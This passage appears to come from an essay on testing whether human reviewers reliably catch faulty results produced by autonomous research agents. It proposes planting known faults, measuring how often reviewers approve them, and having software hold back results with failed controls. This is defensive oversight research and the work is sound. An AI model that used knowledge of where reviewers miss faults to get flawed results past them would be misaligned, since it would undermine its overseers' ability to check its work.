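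Laboratories would need to test whether a view like this works for their own staff. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) argues that human oversight is another stage of verification and that researchers must establish its reliability. A laboratory could plant known faults in some runs, mix them with sound ones and record which results its reviewers reject. It could also ask reviewers to identify the faulty step or say there is none, as in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026). If reviewers often approve results with failed controls, the laboratory can have software withhold those results until someone resolves the failure.
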